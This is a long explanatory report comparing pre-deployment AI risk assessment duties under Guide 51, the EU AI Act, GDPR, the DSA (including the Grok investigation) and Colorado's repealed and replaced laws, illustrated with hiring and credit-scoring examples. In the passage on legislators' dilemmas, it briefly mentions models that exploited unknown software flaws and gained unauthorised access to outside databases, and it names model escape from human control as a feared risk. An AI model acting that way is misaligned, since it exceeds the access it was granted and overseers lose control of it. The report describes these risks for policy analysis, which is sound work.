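# Risk assessment laws for AI compared, and the problem of measuring risk before deployment

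## What is an AI risk assessment, and why do laws require one before deployment?

An AI risk assessment is a documented process in which an organisation identifies the harms an AI system could cause, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Aviation, nuclear power and the medical device industry have long used such assessments. Lawmakers have more recently begun to require them for AI, usually before deployment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, Canada's rules on automated decisions in government and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 all contain some version of this requirement. They differ on who must do the assessment, which harms count and who can read the result. Much of their vocabulary, however, comes from product safety engineering.

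### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft technical standards. Harm is injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

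Suppose a hospital buys a program from a software firm to rank applications for nursing jobs. The program gives low scores to people with a gap in their work history, many of whom stopped work to raise children. That scoring pattern is the hazard, and the harm is a qualified nurse missing out on a job. In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. As an invented example, say one applicant in ten has a career gap, the program wrongly puts half of those applicants at the bottom of the list, and a recruiter who rereads the files rescues four out of five of them. The probability of a wrongful rejection is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one applicant in a hundred. If the hospital drops the recruiter's check, the probability rises to five in a hundred, even though the program hasn't changed.

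It is less obvious that a lost job counts as harm. Guide 51 lists harm to health, property and the environment, which hardly covers it. The AI Act defines risk but not harm, though its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The British product safety regulator's definition, in OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), is wider and includes economic loss and the failure to deliver a benefit. The general management standard ISO 31000 takes a quite different approach, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. If the objectives are the hospital's, and the hospital fills its posts quickly, an assessor could follow that standard without ever considering the rejected nurse. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide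 51 for safety work for a similar reason, because it puts harm to people first.

Real assessors rarely have figures as neat as those above. When there is too little data to estimate a likelihood, OPSS recommends using expert judgement, with a written rationale and an estimate of how uncertain the judgement is.

### The assessment cycle

Before looking for hazards, the assessor defines the scope (the product, its likely users and its intended use) and sets an acceptance criterion, the rule for how much residual risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC also require attention to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, the hospital might use the ranking program to decide which of its existing staff to dismiss.

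Next the assessor identifies the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimates the risk from each, and compares it with the criterion. If the risk is too high, it has to be reduced, and Guide 51 ranks the ways to do that. The first choice is to change the design, because a design change tends to keep working. The second is to add guards and protective devices, which can fail or be bypassed. The last is to give users instructions, which they may not follow. For the hospital, the equivalents would be a program that ignores career gaps, a compulsory second look by a recruiter, and a warning in the manual. The assessor then repeats these steps, because reducing one risk can create another. For example, a program that no longer sees work history may give more weight to the applicant's school. The assessor records the findings and the reasoning so that others can check them, and repeats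 the assessment when the product or its use changes.

Comparing the estimated risk with the criterion requires a judgment that measurement cannot settle. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Two assessors with identical estimates can therefore disagree about whether a system is safe without either having made a mistake.

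Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific standards for this cycle were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. These standards are hard to apply to general-purpose models from the first step, because a model that can write code, give medical information and plan a holiday has no single use to assess, unlike a ranking program, whose intended use can be stated in a sentence.

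### Models, systems and those who answer for them

The hospital's supplier probably pays another company for access to a large language model and has added its own instructions, screens and database. The language model is the *model*, and the finished ranking program is the *system*. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks and that may form the core of a larger system.

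A developer, called a "provider" in EU law, builds a model or system and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. The language model company developed the model, the software firm developed the system, and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that wrote its own ranking program would be both developer and deployer, because the AI Act treats supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service.

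People in these roles each have only part of the knowledge an assessment needs. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but may never have heard of the hospital, which knows its applicants and recruiters but cannot see the training data. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which came out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, argues that risk typically depends on both the model and the context in which people develop and use it. A test therefore yields meaningful information only if the tester accounts for that context and for how an output could lead to harm.

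### Evaluation, audit, conformity and impact

Several other activities go by names close to "risk assessment", and the hospital's purchase could involve all of them.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. The software firm might feed its program a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap, and count how often the score drops. That gives one of the three figures in the calculation above, but the number of applicants with gaps and the vigilance of the recruiter have to be estimated separately. (Standards bodies also use "risk evaluation" for the comparison with the criterion, which often causes confusion.) An audit is the formal process around such tests. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, reserves the word "audit" for systematic work by an organisation and treats evaluations as tests that auditors run as part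 of that work. If the hospital hires a firm to repeat the career-gap test under an agreed procedure and report the results, it has commissioned an audit.

Under the AI Act, conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The software firm's program could pass and still be a poor choice for a hospital with overworked recruiters.

An impact assessment starts with the people a system affects. The hospital would ask who applies for its nursing jobs, what the ranking may do to each group, and what would happen if it kept its present method. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a study of impact assessments in several fields, distinguishes impacts from harms. In its hiring example, a difference in error rates between men and women is an impact, which an assessor can measure, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm.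 The study recommends making impacts correspond to harms as closely as possible, because an assessor can measure an impact carefully and still miss the harm. It also notes that systems can do harm even when they work exactly as specified. Facial recognition that never made an error could still frighten people away from a demonstration, and no accuracy test would reveal that harm.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, finds that EU legislation on the digital society does not distinguish between impact assessment and risk assessment.

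### From environmental statements to AI law

The impact assessment began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Lynton Caldwell, a professor of government, had told Congress that the bill needed a way to make agencies act on its principles, and Congress added one late, with almost no debate. According to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a US government sourcebook on administrative law, this addition is the core of the statute. For every major federal action that significantly affects the environment, it requires "a detailed statement by the responsible official" on the expected impact, the unavoidable adverse effects and the alternatives. The clause doesn't limit how much damage an action may cause, so an agency may still build a dam after publicly describing the consequences.

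According to the Clinton White House's *National Environmental Policy Act*, NEPA had by then served as a model for more than 25 US states and nearly 90 countries. Data & Society report that lawsuits, further legislation and scholarship also widened the meaning of "impact" from pollution to include traffic, archaeological remains and how fairly damage is distributed between communities. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on algorithmic accountability, concludes from this history that the relations between those who write an impact statement and those who can challenge it matter more than the questions on the form.

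Privacy impact assessments came next. US federal agencies must publish one when they launch or change a process that handles personal information. *Privacy Impact Assessments*, by the US advocacy group EPIC, describes them as the counterpart of environmental impact statements. EU data protection law later placed a similar duty on private companies.

AI risk assessment also draws on product safety law, which developed separately and requires manufacturers to check their goods before sale, using the concepts of risk, hazard and tolerability. Policymakers first responded to AI with ethics codes, which Mantelero judges too vague to guide developers and too weak to restrain companies. In 2018 Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, proposed that public agencies assess their automated decision systems much as they assess building projects, and Canada later required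 its government to carry out such assessments. The EU's AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It includes a fundamental rights impact assessment because the European Parliament pressed for one against a Commission proposal that, in Mantelero's view, had failed to build those rights into its risk model. He calls the lack of worked-out methods for assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act.

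### Why before, and not after

A legislature could let companies release what they like and rely on the courts to make them pay for any damage. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine whether lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

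The case for regulating AI before it causes harm is fairly strong, because companies may be unable to pay for the damage and victims may not sue or win. No company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed thousands. In smaller cases, people may not know they have a claim. A nurse whom a program ranked 400th, for example, will rarely learn that a program was involved. Even a victim who does sue may fail to show what went wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites health care, where patients struggle to distinguish a doctor's breach of duty from a malfunction in part of an AI system, even though a doctor reviewed the output and made the decision. The paper predicts that the problem will be far worse for frontier models that act on their own in many fields. This extrapolates from one sector, but harm seems unlikely to become easier to trace without a supervising doctor. *Generative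 AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's point that even if a finished system is difficult to control, its development is no harder to regulate.

Developers, however, know far more about their models than officials do, and in Shavell's analysis a regulator's ignorance is a reason to prefer liability. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats both methods as imperfect and concludes that using them together is generally best. A duty to assess risk can be understood as a way to reduce the regulator's ignorance, since it makes developers write down what they know. California's SB 53 works on this principle. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies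 the power to verify their claims.

The main objection is that the companies do not know the risks either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even very sophisticated compliance schemes cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system, and that legal and policy scholars have paid too little attention to who pays for those harms afterwards. The objection has less force for the hospital, because discrimination in hiring is an old hazard and the software firm can test for it on past applications before selling a licence. It is much stronger for general-purpose models, because developers cannot list the uses in advance, let alone test them. Yet people had identified some of the hazards of these models early. Singer and colleagues report that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and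 gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Nobody had a dependable estimate of how likely these hazards were, and estimates of their severity were not much firmer. Legislators therefore keep having to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence.

### Two families of duty

Lawmakers have responded with two kinds of duty. The first covers decision systems, meaning AI that makes or shapes decisions about individual people, for example in hiring or lending. Lawmakers fear that such systems could treat many people unfairly while each person sees only their own refusal. This duty applies to a particular use of a system. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) reports growing agreement that an assessment should concern a specific use, and the AI Act also sorts systems into risk categories by use.

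The other family of laws covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Here lawmakers fear rarer and much larger events, such as a biological attack that a model helped to plan or a model that escapes human control. The developer must assess the risks of what the model can do before any deployer has chosen a use for it. The AI Act calls these systemic risks, meaning risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whose effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole can spread at scale. California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws it inspired, address catastrophic risk, which means mass death or very large damage above thresholds in the statute.

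The wording of these definitions could matter to the nurse. If one popular model marked down applicants for career gaps in thousands of hiring programs, a European regulator could at least argue that this was a systemic risk, because the European definition includes fundamental rights. The American definitions are based on deaths and financial damage, so they would give a regulator very little basis for that argument.

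## What does EU law require before an AI system is used?

Several EU laws impose duties to assess AI. The AI Act requires a risk assessment from developers of "high-risk" systems and an impact assessment from some deployers, and it sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment from organisations whose handling of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires one from the largest online platforms. The GDPR and DSA duties already apply, but the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start.

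Suppose a bank (the deployer) buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm (the developer). The system uses each applicant's loan application and account history to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. The bank refuses applicants whose estimated chance is too high.

### Which systems are high-risk

*Article 6* of the EU AI Act describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in many medical devices qualifies this way. The second depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists uses that legislators considered sensitive, including biometric identification, hiring, education, law enforcement and credit.

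Credit scoring is included, according to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), because a score determines whether people can get money and essential services such as housing, electricity and a telephone, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination or create new ones. The Commission interprets the category broadly in its draft guidelines. They define an evaluation of creditworthiness as an assessment of someone's ability and willingness to pay for credit or for services, according to *Essential Services Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. This definition would seem to cover a phone company that checks whether new customers are likely to pay their bills.

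Article 6 also exempts a system with an Annex III use from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The software firm almost certainly couldn't claim this exemption by arguing that its score is preparatory because a loan officer signs each refusal. The exemption never covers profiling, which in EU law means the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification*, the draft guidelines also treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of its use.

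The classification depends heavily on the purpose the developer declares. *High risk AI in financial services*, a reading of the draft by another law firm, William Fry, explains that a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk. Yet a fraud alert can also lead a lender to refuse an honest applicant a loan, and it may use much the same data as a credit score.

The Commission was supposed to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It issued a draft on 19 May, and the guidelines will not be legally binding, as PLMJ's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes. A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. It also narrowed the product route into the high-risk class, so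 that AI used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

### The developer's assessment, step by step

*Article 9* requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk management system and keep it running for as long as the AI system exists. The developer must first identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the scoring firm, discrimination is a known risk, because a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin and a short credit history can count against recent immigrants who have always paid their debts. A recession that makes past repayment records a poor guide to future repayment is at least foreseeable.

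The developer must then estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the bank might pass its scores to a subsidiary that rents out flats, and the subsidiary might use them to choose tenants. If the developer could foresee this use, it would have to assess it even if the sales contract forbade it. The developer later updates its estimates using information from monitoring after sale.

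Next the developer chooses measures to reduce the risks, in Guide 51's order of preference: design changes as far as technically feasible, then controls, then information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. The scoring firm could drop postcodes from the data, send borderline cases to a loan officer, and warn the bank which applicants the system scores least reliably. The firm must also consider whether the system is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups. A bank that builds its own system may combine these steps with risk procedures that other EU law already requires.

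Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. If most banks in a country bought the same scoring system, a person wrongly refused by one bank would probably be refused by the others that use it. The developer could arguably leave this serious harm out of its risk assessment, because it results from the developer's market share and no design change would fix it.

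The developer must test the system before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. This means deciding what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Suppose a firm is developing a system to assess loan applications. It decides that, among people who would repay, the refusal rate for women may be at most two percentage points higher than for men. It then tests the system on 2,000 men and 2,000 women who repaid past loans. The system would have refused 160 of the men (8 per cent) and 220 of the women (11 per cent), so the gap is three points and the system fails. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the firm could have seen this result and then set the limit at four points.

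A threshold for the measured gap isn't enough, though, because the sample is small. With these numbers, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. If the test had shown a gap of 1.5 points, the system would have appeared to pass, even though a true gap of three points would still have been within the margin of error. The firm also has to set how certain it must be, and more certainty requires more past borrowers. The sample also includes only people who received a bank loan, and adding more of them wouldn't correct that. Nobody knows how many of the people banks turned away would have repaid.

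Testing for ethnic bias is harder still, because EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health. Under strict conditions, the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias when other data is not enough. The 2026 regulation extended this permission to deployers, so the bank could check the scores itself, though the regulation does not require it to.

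### How much risk is acceptable?

After these measures, Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no level, prescribes no method for finding one, and does not name the judge. In practice the developer decides. Suppose the scoring firm cannot get the gap below three points, and the bank receives 20,000 applications a year from women who would repay. The gap then costs 600 of them a loan. The firm may consider this acceptable because the bank's loan officers used to do worse, or unacceptable because the burden falls on one sex. Article 9 does not settle which comparison to make. (Discrimination law may still forbid the result, whatever the firm decides.)

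Before the Act passed, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach unworkable. The draft required developers to reduce "any" residual risk to an acceptable level. The paper supported amendments that would have added considerations of reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, along with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. The final text meets part of the criticism by replacing "any" with "relevant" and leaving out risks that the developer cannot reasonably reduce, but it still has no test for weighing costs against benefits.

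*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to fill the gap with a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company keeps reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The scoring firm would have to aim for a two-point gap, even if three points seemed tolerable, unless the improvement were disproportionately expensive. This would make the judgment easier to inspect, because the firm would have to record which improvements it rejected and why. But somebody would still have to decide how much it is worth to prevent a wrongful refusal, and the Act does not require developers to use the principle.

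### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The developer must next show through a conformity assessment that its system meets the Act's requirements. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", a procedure in which the developer checks its own work. For example, the firm that chose the two-point threshold for its credit score also certifies that the score meets it. According to the German technical organisation VDE, internal control does not involve a notified body, the EU's term for an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

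Developers of biometric systems may use internal control too, but only if they have applied harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for them). Otherwise, a notified body has to assess the system. For AI in products such as medical devices, the check becomes part of the assessment that the product already needs. The 2026 regulation clarifies that adding high-risk AI does not by itself make a third-party assessment mandatory. If the product's own legislation allows self-assessment against harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose that route if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

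A certified system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the developer planned and documented in advance. This matters for credit scoring because lenders update their models as the economy changes. A firm that described its yearly retraining in the original documentation could probably retrain without a new assessment.

### The bank's own assessments

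Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, because the firm that makes the software doesn't know, for example, who applies to a particular bank or what the bank does when an applicant complains. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 links the inclusion of private companies to tasks in the public interest, such as education, health care and housing. The duty covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The boundary is a little odd in places. For example, a public hospital that uses a program to rank applicants for nursing jobs must carry out an assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same program to hire cashiers does not have to.

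The bank has to describe where in its lending process it will use the score, for how long, and how often. It must also identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, using information from the developer, and describe how its staff will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A useful assessment would list recent immigrants with short credit histories as an affected group and specify which employee can overturn a refusal. The bank then sends its results to the national market surveillance authority using a template from the Commission's AI Office.

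Article 27 does not set a standard that the assessed risk must meet. A bank that reported a grave risk and a weak complaints procedure would have completed its assessment, much as an American agency may build a dam after describing the damage it would do. In similar cases, the bank may also rely on earlier assessments or on one from the developer, and the article does not require it to ask applicants for their views. National governments may be able to demand more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that member states can add to Article 27's requirements for public-sector deployers, but not to the duties of developers, which are the same throughout the EU.

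The bank must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The assessment is required before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article specifically lists systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. The bank must describe the processing and its purposes, assess the risks to applicants and set out its safeguards.

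The GDPR is stricter than the AI Act in three ways. The bank must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 of the AI Act does not require. Reading three years of card payments to decide on a loan of 2,000 euros might fail this test even if the resulting score were accurate and fair. The bank must also seek the views of the people concerned, where appropriate. If its assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

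The two assessments overlap, since a credit score always uses personal data. activeMind.legal, a law firm specialising in data protection, explains that the data protection assessment can cover part, but not all, of what Article 27 requires. Under the 2026 regulation, the bank may refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of writing them again. This saves work without much reducing applicants' protection, as long as the reused passages also cover harms unrelated to privacy.

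### The postponement of 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products under Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The delay covers the classification rules, the developer's risk management and the deployer's fundamental rights assessment. A bank that starts scoring applicants in December 2026 therefore has to complete only the GDPR assessment.

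The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because standards, common specifications, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time. In their view, keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs without good reason. They also said the changes were not meant to reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

Digital rights groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), attacked the package as a rollback of protections when the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The treatment of older systems partly supports their objection. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one copy has been lawfully sold, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. The sixteen-month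 delay therefore enlarges the group of systems that may never have to follow the rules. The scoring firm could start selling its system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years, and its customers would not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank has no such deadline.

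The legislators' argument is stronger for products, because a medical device must still pass the safety checks that applied before the AI Act. A loan applicant can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but these laws mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It allows the Commission to lift particular requirements for other products where existing safety legislation gives equal protection, and it lets more small and medium-sized companies use simplified documentation.

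### Platforms, and the Grok investigation

The DSA's duty applies to services that people already use. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These risks are the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, gender-based violence, and harm to minors and to health. Platforms must also carry out an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, though the platform itself initially decides whether a feature meets that test. Article 35 then requires platforms to take measures to reduce the risks.

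The most public test of the duty has involved X, Elon Musk's social network. X has built the chatbot Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people, including children, on request to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

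On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it carried out a special risk assessment before launching the Grok features and sent the report to the Commission. On the same day the Commission widened an older case against X to cover its switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

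X's published reports suggest that it will have difficulty with both questions. Vergnolle finds that none of the three annual reports mentions Grok as a risk. One calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. The sections on protecting minors deal mostly with checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose picture someone else uploads. Vergnolle concludes from the corporate and technical links between X and Grok that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. If X argued that Grok is a separate product and the Commission agreed, platforms could avoid the duty to assess a risky feature by placing it in a sister company.

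The case was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began, and the Commission had apparently announced neither preliminary findings nor a decision. This pace is not unusual, since the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements in April 2024 and published preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials faulted Meta for failing to assess properly how severe and probable the risk was, for paying too little attention to tactics that fraudsters used repeatedly, and for leaving the risk largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta had at least identified the risk, so if the Commission applies the same standard to X and treats Grok as part of the service, reports that omit Grok altogether should fail. The fine for such a breach can reach 6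 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The outcome is also under political pressure. X is already challenging a separate DSA fine of 120 million euros over its blue checkmarks, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support that challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban systems that create this hazard. From 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems meant to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, unless the developer has put reasonable safeguards in place. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions help much while the existing ones go unenforced. The ban does avoid one weakness of the DSA duty, since a developer cannot escape the ban by leaving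 a feature out of a report. For other hazards of AI inside very large platforms, the 2026 regulation makes the platform's own DSA assessment the starting point for the Commission's checks under the AI Act, which is of little use when the assessment does not mention the AI.

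## What do US rules require for automated decisions about people?

The United States has no general federal law that requires private companies to assess a decision system before they use it, so most of the duties come from states and cities. Colorado passed a wide-ranging assessment law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before anyone had enforced it. The new law drops the assessments and gives people notice, an explanation and an opportunity for human review. California's privacy regulator has required risk assessments since January 2026. A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave federal agencies separate instructions for their own AI, and New York City has a narrower law on bias audits of hiring tools.

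### What Colorado planned

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or essential government services. It addressed only one harm, "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. If the hospital whose program marks down nursing applicants with career gaps had been in Denver, the act would probably have covered that hazard, because more women than men leave work to raise children. The hospital would not have had to treat random rejections of good nurses as a risk.

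The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. In a suit by the state attorney general, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out the act's more specific duties, but the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Companies therefore had a strong reason to carry out those duties.

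Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained the system on, what its known limitations were, and how they had tested it for performance and discrimination before sale. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

Deployers had to run a risk management programme, with staff and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. The act measured the programme against recognised frameworks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it every year, and repeat it within 90 days of any substantial modification. (The text didn't expressly require the first assessment to come before launch, though legislators presumably intended that.) The assessment had to cover:

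- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the categories of data going in, and the outputs
- any data the deployer had used to customise the system
- the metrics used to evaluate performance, and the known limitations
- what the deployer told people about the system
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment

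After a modification, the deployer also had to state how far its actual use had matched the uses the developer intended.

This list required deployers to report "any metrics used", and only information they reasonably had. A hospital that had never compared the scores of men and women could therefore have filled in every heading without giving any figures on discrimination. To fault the hospital, Colorado's attorney general would have had to argue that a careful hospital would have made that comparison. The EU's Article 9 requires developers to test against thresholds fixed in advance.

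Applicants had no right to read the assessment. The attorney general could demand a copy, which the act exempted from the state's open records law. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment if they used the system as intended, did not train it on their own data, and shared any comparable assessment from the developer. The act treated insurers, and banks under equivalent supervision, as already compliant.

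### From delay to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but told legislators he had reservations, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and a special session that August only delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the suit relied on the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and challenged the rules on algorithmic discrimination in particular. The act's definition of discrimination was an obvious target for an equal protection claim because it excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity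 or redress historical discrimination".

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

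The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old act was apparently still in the statutes when its start date of 30 June 2026 passed. This made little practical difference because only the attorney general could enforce the act, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed he would not. EPIC expected the repeal to make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could still delay the new law.

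Businesses had objected mainly to how broad the risk management and impact assessment duties were, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, came to accept part of that criticism, calling the first bill "pretty aggressive" and saying he had perhaps been ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Senate President James Coleman, his co-sponsor on the new bill, said he once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later when he applied as James.

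Coleman told the story to explain why the technology must not discriminate, but his two applications also served as a test for discrimination. The old act at least pushed companies towards such tests, while the new one leaves rejected applicants to discover for themselves that something is wrong.

EPIC objects to the loss of the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also criticises the long list of exempt industries and the lack of a right for individuals to sue under the law. Individuals could not sue under the 2024 act either, which also left enforcement to the attorney general.

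### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision. It covers much the same areas as before, but no longer includes legal services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Health care organisations are largely exempt except when they hire, so the Denver hospital would still have to comply.

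The hospital must first give notice that it uses such a program, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects a nurse, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the program's part in it, and to tell her how to ask for more information. She can then have factual errors in her data corrected and ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to overturn the decision and "does not default to the system output". The hospital must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

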